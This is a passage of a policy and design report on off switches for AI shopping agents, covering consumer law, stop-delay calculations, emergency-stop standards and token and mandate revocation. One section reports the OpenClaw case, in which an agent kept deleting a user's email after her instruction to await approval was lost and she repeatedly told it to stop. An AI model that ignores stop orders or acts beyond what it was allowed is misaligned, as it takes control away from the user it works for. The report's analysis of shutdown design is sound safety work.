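The most likely place for such a rule in EU law is the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission's planned update of online consumer protection. As of December 2026, it is not law. In July, Busch expected the Commission to publish its proposal in the third quarter of the year. A proposal is not binding until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and businesses then usually get time to adapt, so a supplier designing a product for next year cannot count on the Act to settle the matter.

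The Commission has explored a general duty of "fairness by design". According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, it would require traders to take technical and organisational measures to protect consumers at every stage of developing a product. An enforcement authority could argue that an agent with a payment card and no off switch breaches this duty, while a supplier could answer that a spending cap and a confirmation step are enough to meet it. The duty alone would not settle the question, and DIGITALEUROPE objected to the idea because of this kind of vagueness.

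Busch thinks the Act will probably make targeted changes to existing laws instead of rewriting them. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), an earlier report from the think tank that published Busch's paper, also recommended that the Act fill gaps and simplify the rules.

Busch wants the Commission to begin by explaining how current law applies to AI agents, while closing the worst gaps so that consumers keep control. Busch considers three gaps particularly urgent, none of them about off switches: whether contracts made by agents are valid, how to protect agents from manipulation by traders, and how an agent can acknowledge a duty to pay.

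Busch considers regulating shopping agents too late a greater risk than regulating them too early, because the EU regulated online platforms only after changing them had become difficult and costly. The argument for waiting is that nobody knows yet which kinds of shopping agents will succeed, so rules written now may fit later products badly. That argument seems even weaker for off switches, because users will sometimes want to stop their agents whatever technology future agents use.

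### Business users and the UNCITRAL model law

If a café owner buys the fridge for the café, most consumer law does not apply. The closest international text for such a buyer is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024. It is a template for national legislation and has force only in countries that enact it.

The model law covers whether automated contracts are valid and whose contracts they are, but it does not require anyone to build an off switch. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a trader cannot rely on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the trader knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. A supplier who normally sells the café ten litres of milk a week might therefore have to query an order for four hundred. This rule may release the café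 from that order, but it does not stop the agent from placing another.

Contracts could fill the gap for both kinds of buyer. The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms that businesses and consumers could put into their agreements. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* dates the project from December 2025 to March 2027, while an earlier description, *ELI UNCITRAL Model Contractual Terms on Digital Assistants*, had it ending in November 2026. The terms will cover the supply of an assistant and the purchases made through it. A Commission expert group is also drafting model terms for AI contracting, and Busch, a member, expects the group to draw on the UNCITRAL text as well.

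Model terms bind only the parties who adopt them, but they can be more precise than legislation. A supplier could promise that no new order will leave its servers more than a minute after the user presses "off". If orders were still going out an hour later, the user could sue for breach of contract without having to show that any statute requires an off switch. Consumers can rarely negotiate such a clause, so they will get it only if suppliers see an advantage in offering it, or if a consumer organisation or regulator persuades them to.

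### Britain

British consumer law applies to a fridge sold only in Britain, but the EU's AI Act and Data Act don't. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, issued guidance in 2026 on how businesses can comply with it when they use AI agents. The guidance cannot create a new duty to provide an off switch, which would require legislation.

Since April 2025, the law behind the guidance has let the authority decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If a supplier labels a setting "off" but the setting only silences notifications while the assistant keeps placing orders, the authority could treat the label as misleading. A supplier who openly sold an assistant with no off switch would be harder to pursue, since it would have misled nobody.

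How much this matters today depends on what agents in Britain can do. *AI shopping agents*, by the international law firm CMS, distinguishes tools that suggest products, leaving the human to carry out the transaction, from agents that complete the purchase. Some agents could complete purchases in Britain in the summer of 2025, but guardrails introduced since then prevent it. CMS thinks this may change as people run personal agents such as OpenClaw, which can deal with other agents on their behalf. A person who sets up such an agent may have no supplier in the usual sense, in which case the law could not easily require anyone to build the switch.

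Twigg-Flesner (2025), who helped write the European Law Institute's model rules, argues in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* that the rules provide a template for developing British law. Britain could adopt them without waiting for the EU.

### The United States

American laws on who is responsible for an electronic agent's contracts don't require anyone to provide a way to stop the agent. Users have to rely on laws about payments and deception instead.

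Federal payment rules give users a partial stop. Under Regulation E, a person can halt a preauthorised electronic transfer from a bank account by telling the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. The rule covers transfers that recur at substantially regular intervals, so it would help a household with a fixed milk delivery every Monday, but probably not one whose assistant buys milk whenever the shelf looks empty. It does not cover credit cards. Three business days is also a long notice period when the assistant can place another order tonight. Separate federal rules require online sellers to offer simple ways to stop recurring charges, but these are about cancelling subscriptions.

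The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. As in Britain, this power protects users whose off switch doesn't do what the supplier promised, but it does much less for users who never had one.

State laws on automated decisions cover decisions that businesses make about people, rather than actions an agent takes for its user. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), an American think tank, compares two such laws in Colorado. The Colorado Privacy Act of 2021 covers profiling that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A newer law regulates the decision-making technology itself and gives consumers rights when it "materially influences a consequential decision" that affects them. Many companies will have to follow both. California's rules let people opt out of some automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans,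 and businesses must comply from January 2027.

These laws protect people from decisions that companies make using software. If a lender uses AI to refuse someone a loan, the applicant may have rights against the lender. If a household's own assistant buys too much milk, the laws are unlikely to help, because no company has made a consequential decision about the household.

The Regulatory Review urges American regulators to act now on shopping agents, as retailers including Walmart, Amazon and Target compete to build tools that can complete transactions. Until regulators act, an American household's right to an off switch depends mostly on what the supplier has promised.

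### What each rule makes stoppable

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. For the fridge in the example, the user has a binding right to stop only the payment, under the payment rules.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who must act | What must be stoppable | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Law Institute model rules, Article 6 | No | The assistant's supplier, if a legislature adopts the rules | Individual contracts, through confirmation or objection, unless the supplier offers a full opt-out | Adopted 15 April 2025 |
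| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Yes, for high-risk systems only | The system's provider | The AI system, which must halt in a safe state | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Data Act, Article 36 | Yes, unless the proposed deletion has taken effect | The vendor of the smart contract, or a business that deploys it for others | Automated performance of an agreement to share data | Applied from 12 September 2025 |
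| EU Payment Services Directive | Yes, through national law | The user's bank or other payment provider | Future payments in a series | Applied from January 2018 |
| Digital Fairness Act | No | Not settled | Not settled | Not yet law |
| UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting | Only where a country enacts it | National legislatures | Nothing | 2024 |
| European Law Institute model contract terms | Only on parties who adopt them | The parties to the contract | Not settled | Project runs to March 2027 |
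| UK guidance on AI agents | No, but the consumer law behind it is | Businesses that use AI agents | No general duty to provide a stop | 2026 |
| US Regulation E | Yes | The user's bank | Regular preauthorised transfers, with three business days' notice | In force |

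## How easy the off switch must be to reach

A supplier can provide a working off switch but put it where few users will find it in time. EU law requires a related control, the button for withdrawing from an online purchase, to be "easily accessible", but that phrase alone gives little guidance on what to build or how to test it. It helps to ask how long it takes someone in the household to stop the assistant, and which members can do so when the internet is down or the assistant is busy with an order.

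### What a slow switch costs

Suppose a fault makes the fridge's assistant place a €45 order every two minutes, and the €80 weekly cap has also failed. The first order goes out two minutes after the fault begins. The user notices the problem four minutes after the fault begins and takes 20 seconds to reach the control, and the command takes effect 10 seconds later. The stop delay is four and a half minutes, and in that time the assistant places two orders, totalling €90.

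If the user has to find a phone, reset a forgotten password and search through an app, reaching the off switch might take six minutes. The stop delay is then 10 minutes and 10 seconds, and the agent places five orders totalling €225. The fault is the same and the user notices it just as quickly, so the extra €135 comes from the design of the switch.

The calculation is:

stop delay = time to notice + time to reach the control + time to take effect

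The number of orders is the stop delay divided by the time between orders, rounded down, if the first order comes a full interval after the fault begins. The table shows the results for four designs, with times in minutes and seconds.

| Design | Notice | Reach | Take effect | Stop delay | Orders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the fridge door | 4:00 | 0:20 | 0:10 | 4:30 | 2 | €90 |
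| App behind a forgotten password | 4:00 | 6:00 | 0:10 | 10:10 | 5 | €225 |
| Button on the door, but the supplier's server checks for a stop only every five minutes | 4:00 | 0:20 | up to 5:00 | up to 9:20 | up to 4 | up to €180 |
| Button on the door, plus a phone alert after each order | 3:00 | 0:20 | 0:10 | 3:30 | 1 | €45 |

A slow server can cancel most of the benefit of a well-placed button. Once both are quick, the user saves money mainly by noticing sooner. The last row assumes the user reads the alert one minute after the first order.

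A tester should measure how many seconds the stop takes, not how many orders get through, because the number of orders depends partly on luck. In the first row, a button that took effect a minute later would still let only two orders through, because the third isn't due until the sixth minute. On average, though, each minute of delay costs €22.50.

### An agent that ignored its owner's messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps, when it began rapidly deleting her email. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer. Ahmed (2026) reported the incident for Fortune in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and Krebs on Security (2026) gave the same account. Both rely on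 Yue's own posts. A speaker at a conference the next month said that the agent had deleted her "entire inbox", but Yue's posts don't establish that.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reproduced Yue's posts and described her published screenshot. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it again in capitals. The agent kept running commands to delete old messages throughout.

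Yue had told the agent to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. By her account, her inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits, and her instruction was lost in the process. That explains why the agent started deleting. It probably carried on because the software passed her messages to the model as more conversation, when it should have treated them as commands to end the run.

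OpenClaw's developers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. The Openclaw Newsletter lists a release, numbered for 24 February, the day after Willison's post, that recognised more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw". OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's orders among the phrases that abort a run.

This repair helps only users who happen to send one of the listed phrases as a message of its own. By default, any other message sent during a run only steers it at the model's next step. "Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, although a frightened person might naturally type it. Stopping background programs that the agent has started takes a separate command, which the user has to ask the agent to run. A "Stop" button in the chat window, handled by the surrounding software without going through the model, would spare users from having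 to guess the right words.

### Emergency stops on machines

Engineers solved much of this problem for factory machines long ago. The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It covers machinery that can injure people, so it doesn't apply to a grocery assistant, but several of its requirements suit one well.

A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of trapped people. On the fridge, one press would stop an order in progress but leave the cooling and door alarm working.

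After someone presses the button, the stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and start commands must have no effect in the meantime. The reset must only make starting possible again, not start the machine itself. Likewise, when the account holder unlocks the assistant, it should wait for an instruction before it buys anything, or it may immediately repeat the order that made someone stop it.

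ISO also wants people to be able to press the switch without first thinking about the consequences. If a notice about unfinished tasks, such as a booked flight with no hotel, appears before the stop, the user has to read it and decide what to do while the agent is still acting. It is better to halt new actions first, then show what is unfinished and let the user choose whether the agent should complete it.

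ISO requires that if a machine has several emergency stops, people must be able to see which part each one covers. A fridge button marked only "Off" doesn't show what it turns off. A person who fears that it will also turn off the cooling may hesitate or leave it alone, so "Stop ordering" is a better label.

Emergency stops also have to be easy to see. European Commission guidance describes a red button on a yellow background as clearly visible and quickly accessible. IDEC, which makes industrial switches, says the operator and anyone else who might need the button should be able to reach it directly, at a height of 0.6 to 1.7 metres. An unwanted milk order won't injure anyone, so a fridge could have a small raised button beside the handle instead of a large red one.

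The standard allows emergency stops to complement other safeguards but not to replace them. Likewise, an off switch should not replace a spending cap. The timeline in an earlier edition, ISO (1996), begins when a person realizes that the machine must stop, but the stop delay starts earlier, when the fault begins.

### Button, touchscreen, app or voice

A physical button is usually the best main control for an embedded assistant. It stays in one place, it needs no login, and visitors can use it. However, the user has to be at home to press it.

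If a fridge already has a touchscreen, putting the off switch there is cheaper for the maker than adding a physical button. But industrial rules don't accept a touchscreen as an emergency stop, partly because it can lose power or be reprogrammed, according to Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* Those rules also require the button to force an electrical contact open, which would be excessive for a fridge. Still, if the assistant freezes the screen, it also freezes any off switch on it. A maker who uses the screen should run the switch as a separate program and keep it visible on every page, even while a recipe video is playing.

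An app makes a good second control. It lets the user stop the assistant from the office, but it depends on a charged phone, a signal and usually a login.

Voice is convenient when someone's hands are full, but it is slow and less reliable. In *The present looks nothing like the Jetsons*, a study of voice assistants and EU law, De Conca (2023) notes that users must wait for the assistant to finish its sentences before they can move on. An assistant reading out a forty-item basket might talk for two minutes. Voice control therefore needs a stop word that interrupts speech at once, and the fridge should recognise it without sending the recording to a server.

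#### When the connection fails

An off button on the fridge may not work if the assistant runs on the supplier's server and the household's internet is down, because the server won't receive the command and will keep placing orders.

One solution is for the fridge to confirm to the server every minute that the assistant is still switched on, and for the server to stop ordering if the confirmations stop. Pressing "off" on the door then takes effect within about a minute, even if the router is unplugged. An ordinary internet failure also interrupts the ordering, but a late grocery order does little harm, and ordering can resume when the connection returns. If someone pressed "off" during the outage, the fridge must report that before ordering resumes.

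The user also needs to know whether a control is working. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, points out that people must be able to tell an active emergency stop from an inactive one. If a phone app has lost contact with the server when the user taps the off switch, it should show that it is still trying to connect and suggest the button on the door. Its label should change to "off" only when the server has confirmed the stop.

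#### When the agent is busy

The effect of a stop control can also change while an agent is working. In GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, the user must press Escape twice within half a second to cancel a running operation, according to GitHub. If the user has queued further instructions, the second press removes the most recent one. If the agent is asking for permission, one press refuses the request and the agent carries on. GitHub says Ctrl+C stops everything at once.

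Programmers can learn what an off switch does in each state, and a gentler key lets them correct the agent without ending its work. People who use a fridge's off switch twice a year will not remember those differences, so its button should do the same thing every time.

#### People with disabilities

A control that most of the household can reach in 20 seconds may be unusable for one member. A blind person can't find a touchscreen button by feel, and someone who can't speak clearly can't use a voice command. A person with a tremor may be unable to press a key twice in half a second. The industrial height limit of 1.7 metres is also too high for many wheelchair users. American accessibility standards put the highest reach at about 1.2 metres.

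Makers already know how to deal with most of this. Samsung puts raised points on fridge buttons so that people with low vision can find them. Its screens can read their contents aloud, and on the largest models the display can shift down for someone who can't reach the top. But Samsung's list of these features doesn't include a way to turn off the camera that recognises food. Some of the features also need Wi-Fi and a Samsung account, so a person who relies on them could lose access to a switch if the internet fails.

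The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers smartphones and online shopping services but not fridges. A supplier may therefore be legally required to make the app accessible but not the controls on the fridge door. The simplest remedy is to offer at least two controls that depend on different abilities, such as a raised button and a voice command.

### Legal yardsticks of ease

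Three EU rules set how easy it must be to get out of something. A designer can borrow from each, though none directly governs a shopping assistant's off switch.

Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applies this strictly. If people consent with one click on a website, the company can't make them phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw. For the fridge, this would mean that if one tap on the door starts the assistant, another tap there should stop it.

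This comparison doesn't work when starting is hard. The household may have spent ten minutes entering a payment card and two supermarket accounts, but it shouldn't need that long to stop the assistant. The comparison also doesn't work when the assistant is on from the start, because the user took no step to compare with. That matters because people tend to keep default settings, as BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) notes.

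The online withdrawal button, which EU law has required since 19 June 2026, sets an absolute standard. A trader who sells through a website or app must display the button prominently, label it clearly, and keep it available for as long as the buyer has the right to withdraw from the purchase. The buyer identifies the contract and then presses a second button to confirm. That second press is reasonable for returning a coffee machine, but it only adds delay when someone is trying to stop an agent that is placing orders. The trader must also send a receipt with the date and time. Suppliers should send one when an off switch is used, so that the household can prove which orders came after the stop.

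The third rule is in the Digital Services Act, which bans online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate people. Article 25(3) lets the Commission issue guidelines on how the ban applies to particular practices, including making a service harder to end than to join. This is the same comparison as in the GDPR, with the same weakness. The ban is also unlikely to bind the fridge's supplier, because it covers platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

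Turning the assistant off should never take more steps than turning it on. One action at a visible, permanent control should be enough, even if the set-up was long.

### What added steps do

The best-known evidence on added steps comes from Amazon Prime, the retailer's paid membership. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that people could join with one or two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad". According to internal documents that Business Insider reported in 2022, cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced it.

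That figure doesn't prove that the steps stopped 14% of the people who wanted to leave. The pages reminded members of their benefits, which may have persuaded some to stay, and other things may have changed at the same time. But Amazon would have had little reason to keep a longer process if it made no difference. In September 2025, without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case and to let members cancel easily through the same method they had used to join.

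Extra steps do more damage when a user is trying to stop an agent than when they are trying to cancel a subscription. A Prime member who gives up and then cancels a day later has usually lost very little. If the faulty assistant places an order every two minutes, a user who gives up for a day would come back to 720 more orders.

Designers call such obstacles dark patterns or deceptive design. One common type is the "roach motel", which is easy to enter and hard to leave. Another is nagging, where the software repeats a request until the user gives in. The fridge's screen might show a bright button marked "Pause for an hour" above a small grey "Turn off", or warn that the children will have no milk for breakfast. After the household switches the assistant off, the fridge might ask every morning whether to turn it back on.

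De Conca admits that the line between persuasion and deception is hard to draw, since advertisers have always tried to influence customers. The line is easier to draw for an off switch, because the supplier can wait until the assistant has stopped before arguing for keeping it, so that reading the argument doesn't delay the shutdown.

BEUC wants the EU to ban dark patterns generally and to require a cancellation button for subscriptions. It also suggests that traders run behavioural tests to check that their interfaces don't mislead people. Such tests suit off switches particularly well. A supplier can ask twenty people who have never seen the fridge to stop the ordering, and time them. If five give up, the switch isn't easy to reach, even if the manual lists only a few steps.

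### How current products compare

Most widely used AI features summarise or write text and don't buy anything, so their off switches are less urgent, but these switches still show where large companies put such controls. Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools Like Gemini, Apple Intelligence, Copilot* and *Unplugged* (2026), a guide from the security company Kaspersky, give the steps for several products.

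| Product | Steps to switch off | What the control covers |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, from version 148 | Settings, AI Controls, "Block AI enhancements" | The browser's AI features |
| Apple Intelligence | Settings, Apple Intelligence & Siri, one toggle | All of Apple Intelligence |
| Galaxy AI on Samsung phones | Settings, Galaxy AI, choose a tool, one toggle | One tool at a time |
| Copilot in Windows 11 Home | Start menu, search for Copilot, right-click, uninstall | The Copilot app, but not Copilot inside Word or Excel |
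| Copilot in Word on a PC | File, Options, Copilot, clear a box, OK, restart Word | Word only |
| Gmail's "smart features" | Settings, all settings, smart features | The AI features, but also the spelling and grammar check |

Firefox and Apple come closest to a single off switch, although the user still has to know which menu to open. Samsung puts its controls on one page, and Consumer Reports considers them the most straightforward in its guide, but a user who wants everything off has to turn off each tool separately.

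Windows is the worst of these for someone in a hurry. Switching Copilot off in Word takes six actions, the same number as the clicks in Amazon's old cancellation process, and the user then has to repeat the process in Excel. Consumer Reports found that removing Copilot from Windows 11 Pro meant editing the system's configuration, which most people won't attempt. According to Kaspersky, Notepad has its own setting, and Paint had no official one as of March 2026. Many users have also complained that Copilot reinstalled itself, and Kaspersky recommends checking for it weekly for a couple of months.

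Gmail's broad switch has the opposite problem of turning off too much. It also turns off the spelling check, so some people will keep AI features they dislike. A household would face a worse choice if stopping the grocery orders also disabled the fridge's temperature display.

### Accidents, children and hostile users

The easier a switch is to reach, the more often someone will press it by mistake. A button 1.2 metres from the floor is within reach of many small children, and an adult may press it while wiping the door.

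Industry guards against accidental presses through the button's position and shape, for instance with a raised collar around it, called a shroud. A slightly recessed button that the user holds down for one second would prevent most accidental presses in a kitchen. An "Are you sure?" screen is worse because it slows down everyone who means to stop the assistant, and people who can't read the display can't answer it.

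Some accidental stops will still happen. If a child stops the assistant on Monday and nobody notices, the household may run out of milk on Wednesday. The supplier can make this less likely by sending the account holder a message such as "Ordering stopped at 18:02 from the fridge door".

Deliberate misuse is rarer but can be more serious. A former partner who still has the app could keep switching off an assistant that reorders medicine. The account holder should be able to see which phone switched the assistant off each time and remove that phone's access. If the assistant handles medicine, the alert that it has been switched off should repeat until someone acknowledges it.

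A supplier can be too strict about who may switch off an agent. OpenClaw ignores stop commands from senders who aren't on an approved list, according to All Things How, a site that publishes software instructions. This protects the owner from pranks, but if the owner is on a plane, nobody else in the family can stop the agent by message unless the owner has already added them. A button in the home solves this because anyone there can use it.

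#### Whether stopping should need a password

Only restarting the agent should need a password, since only restarting exposes the account holder to new debts. A password on the stop control would block the people who most need to use it, such as a grandparent who is minding the children when the agent's order of forty litres of milk arrives.

Similarly, anyone near an industrial machine may press its emergency stop, but releasing the stop can require a key. IDEC no longer recommends switches that reset with a key because a key left in the button can injure the hand of someone who strikes it, a risk that a restart password avoids.

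When someone stops the assistant from a phone, the phone's lock is enough of a check on who is sending the command. Many apps sign users out after a while for security, which makes sense for spending money but not for stopping the assistant. The supplier can leave a credential on the phone that can only stop the assistant. A thief could then use the phone to interrupt deliveries, such as a regular milk order, but not to order anything.

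### A short test list

These tests are for the fridge and similar agents that make small purchases. The time limits are judgement calls, and an agent that can lose money faster needs shorter ones.

1. Ask people who have never used the fridge to stop the ordering, without a manual or a password. Nearly all of them should manage it within 30 seconds.
2. Press the control once while the assistant is placing an order. No new order should leave the supplier's server more than 10 seconds later.
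3. Unplug the router and press the control on the door. Ordering should stop within about a minute, and should stay off when the connection returns.
4. Stop the assistant from a phone whose app hasn't been opened for a month.
5. Repeat the first test without looking at the screen, then without speaking, and then from a wheelchair.
6. Count the actions needed to turn the assistant on and off. Turning it off should take one action at the fridge, and no offer or warning should appear before the stop.
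7. With the assistant off, restart the fridge, install an update and ask for milk by voice. The assistant should order nothing until the account holder unlocks it and tells it to resume.
8. Wipe the door and lean on it. If this stops the assistant, the account holder should get a message straight away.

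## What must stop when the switch is used

When someone presses "Stop ordering" on the fridge door, the assistant may have work under way in several places. Its main program runs on the supplier's server, another company's software may be comparing prices for it, a digital wallet holds the household's permission to pay, and a supermarket may be about to accept an order. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and that a clean stop has to close each in turn.

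The supplier therefore needs a shutdown procedure that runs when the user presses the button. No step should depend on the agent's cooperation, so ordinary programs that the agent cannot alter must carry out the procedure.

### The shutdown sequence

1. Refuse new actions. The program that turns the model's requests into orders starts rejecting them. This takes a fraction of a second and keeps the problem from growing while the slower steps run.
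2. Halt running tasks, including those of sub-agents, which are other agents that the assistant has started or hired for part of the job. A task that began before the refusal could otherwise carry on to the checkout.
3. Cancel schedules and standing orders. A timer can restart the agent on Friday morning, and a weekly milk subscription at the supermarket doesn't need the agent at all.
4. Revoke access tokens and payment authority. The supermarket and the wallet will then refuse the assistant's requests, even if the supplier has overlooked a copy of it that is still running.
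5. Settle pending actions. For each unfinished order, the supplier finds out what happened and cancels it where that is still possible.
6. Tell the user what the assistant did, what the supplier cancelled and what remains. The household may have only an hour or two to cancel a delivery itself.
7. Stay off through reboots and updates, until the account holder turns the assistant on again.

If the supplier revokes all access to the supermarket account while orders are pending, it usually can't cancel them. It can instead revoke the permission to buy and pay, and leave an ordinary program with a token that can only look up and cancel orders. The supplier deletes the token once the last order is settled. If the supermarket offers only full access, the supplier should revoke it and send the household a link for cancelling orders on the supermarket's website.

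When the assistant is switched off, suppliers should by default cancel any standing order it set up, such as a milk subscription, because nobody will be checking whether the household still needs the goods. They should leave alone orders that a person set up, and ask first if cancelling costs money or the goods include medicine.

The user should get one message within seconds confirming that ordering has stopped, and another when the supplier knows what happened to each order, for example: "Friday's basket is cancelled. Wednesday's delivery (€25) will still arrive unless you cancel it by 22:00. We are waiting to hear about one order for €20." The supplier should also keep the underlying records. Article 36 of the Data Act includes a similar archiving requirement for the smart contracts it covers.

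To keep the assistant off after a factory reset, which erases the fridge's memory, the supplier has to store the off setting on its server as well as in the fridge. Perez describes a common arrangement in chemical plants, where a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. The equivalent here is for the software to treat the assistant as off if it can't find the setting.

### Immediate and controlled stops

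IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which also work well for software.

| Category | In a machine | In an agent | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End every process and revoke all access immediately | A suspected attack, or actions that do serious damage every second |
| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under control, then cut the power | Refuse new actions, finish or undo the step in progress, then revoke access | Most uses of an off switch |
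| 2 | Bring the machine to rest under control and keep the power on | Stop acting but stay logged in | A pause, such as a holiday |

A category 2 stop is not enough for deactivation, because the agent keeps its access and a software fault could restart it. ISO 13850 likewise allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

Perez explains that an escalator's emergency stop can injure riders, so some escalators use a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts. The glide stop brings the steps to rest within 60 inches, about a metre and a half.

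An immediate halt can do damage in software too. Suppose an agent is buying a €400 flight. The airline has taken the money but won't issue a ticket until it receives the passenger's name, which the agent is about to send. If the agent halts immediately, the traveller has no ticket and may spend weeks writing to the airline about a refund. Finishing the step takes three seconds and produces either a ticket or an error message. The agent should not go on to book the hotel, since that is a new action.

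The supplier can't assume it can undo a half-finished step later. Perez, citing a survey by Hang Su and colleagues, reports that many deployed agents lack rollback, the ability to return a system to its earlier state.

A controlled stop is worth the wait if

damage per second × extra seconds < cost of breaking off the step

In the flight example, suppose the agent is also wasting €1 a second on something else. Letting it run for three more seconds costs €3, far less than losing the €400 fare. But if an attacker is using the agent to send €5,000 a second out of a bank account, the same three seconds cost €15,000, and the supplier should cut everything off at once.

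The person pressing the button usually can't tell which case they are in, so a good default is a controlled stop with a time limit. If the step in progress hasn't finished after, say, ten seconds, the supplier's software cuts off access anyway. Grocery ordering rarely needs that long, because abandoning a half-filled basket does almost no harm.

### Access tokens and sub-agents

OAuth, a widely used standard, lets an assistant use the household's supermarket account without the password. The supermarket issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant's program attaches to each request. Access tokens often expire within about an hour. The supermarket may also issue a refresh token, which lasts much longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens. Deleting only the access token then achieves little, because the program can use the refresh token to get another.

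To revoke a token, the supplier's program sends it to a dedicated web address on the supermarket's login server, which then marks it as invalid. RFC 7009, the internet standard for this procedure, recommends that a server revoking a refresh token also invalidate the access tokens issued under the same permission, if it can.

Revocation may still not take effect immediately. Many shops' ordering systems check a token's signature and expiry time but don't check with the login server whether it has been revoked. If the faulty assistant is placing a €45 order every two minutes, the supplier's own block has failed, and the access token has 45 minutes left, the assistant can place 22 more orders, costing €990. If tokens lasted five minutes, it could place two at most, costing €90.

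The shop can also check with the login server before accepting each order. *DAAP* (2026), a proposed authorization protocol for agents, includes such online checks. *AAP* (2026), another proposal, combines short-lived permissions with revocation that must reach other organisations within a fixed time. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that may change or never become standards. With online checks, legitimate orders fail when the login server is down, but for groceries that is a reasonable trade-off.

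Sub-agents make revocation harder. Kolt cites a warning that stopping an agent may require separate action on each of its sub-agents. Suppose the fridge's assistant hires another company's price-comparison agent, which in turn starts an agent that looks for coupons. If the price-comparison agent already has permission to reserve a delivery slot, it may still do so after the assistant stops.

*DAAP* proposes "cascade revocation" for this. Each sub-agent's credential is derived from that of the agent above it, so revoking the assistant's credential invalidates all those below. This works only if every sub-agent uses a derived credential. If the supplier gave the coupon agent its own copy of the household's password, that copy would keep working until the household changed the password. The supplier should therefore never share a password with a sub-agent, and should keep a list of every sub-agent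 the assistant has started.

### Payment mandates in AP2

Access to a supermarket account is separate from permission to pay. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records that permission in "mandates", which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised. Any later change to a mandate would invalidate its signature. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

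AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment, such as a digital wallet provider. Either type can be open, meaning it sets limits for purchases the agent hasn't chosen yet, or closed, meaning it authorises one particular purchase.

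When the fridge orders milk with nobody watching, the process runs as follows.

1. Beforehand, the household approves the open mandates on a screen that no AI model controls. The household's digital key signs them, or the supplier's key does so on its behalf. The mandates also name the agent's own public key.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the supermarket signs a record of its contents and price.
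3. The agent signs the closed mandates with its private key. Each contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the basket and another of the open mandate, so nobody can reuse it for a different purchase.
4. The wallet checks the signatures and limits, then releases a payment token.
5. The supermarket and its payment processor make their own checks and return signed receipts that report success or an error.

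An open payment mandate can limit the payees, the amount of each payment, the total budget, and how often and how many times the agent may pay. For one order of up to €80 a week for a year, the household would sign a mandate allowing 52 weekly payments with a total budget of €4,160. If it turns the assistant off after ten weeks, the signed mandate does not change and still covers 42 payments of up to €80 each, or up to €3,360 in total.

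The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not define a way to revoke a mandate. It recommends giving a mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent complete its task. That works well for an agent waiting to buy concert tickets, but a fridge's task has no natural end. A 28-day mandate would limit the risk to four payments, or €320, but someone in the household would have to approve a new one every four weeks.

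According to the documentation, the shopping agent should also offer a way to manage active mandates. But AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, so the supplier should run the management page with ordinary code and give the AI model no access to it.

A supplier can nonetheless build revocation around AP2. It can destroy the agent's private key, so that nobody can sign another closed mandate. A new key wouldn't match the old mandates, so the household would have to give fresh approval to restart the assistant. The wallet can also refuse the mandate. It already has to track earlier payments to enforce the budget, so keeping a list of cancelled mandates would be a small addition. Doing both is safest, since the supplier controls the key but the wallet belongs to someone else.

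Destroying the key doesn't cancel closed mandates that the agent has already signed. A payment mandate can carry a future execution date, so a payment signed on Monday for Friday could still go through after the household presses the switch on Wednesday. The shutdown program has to find such payments and send the wallet a request to cancel them. AP2's core specification doesn't cover passing mandates between agents, so a supplier that uses sub-agents for purchases has to devise its own way to revoke their authority.

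### Single-use tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

AP2's main rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, ties permission to pay more closely to a single purchase. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes it as an open standard created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the payment token works only once and has a maximum amount and an expiry time. The sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* also limits the token to one merchant and one checkout session, and sets the maximum at $100.

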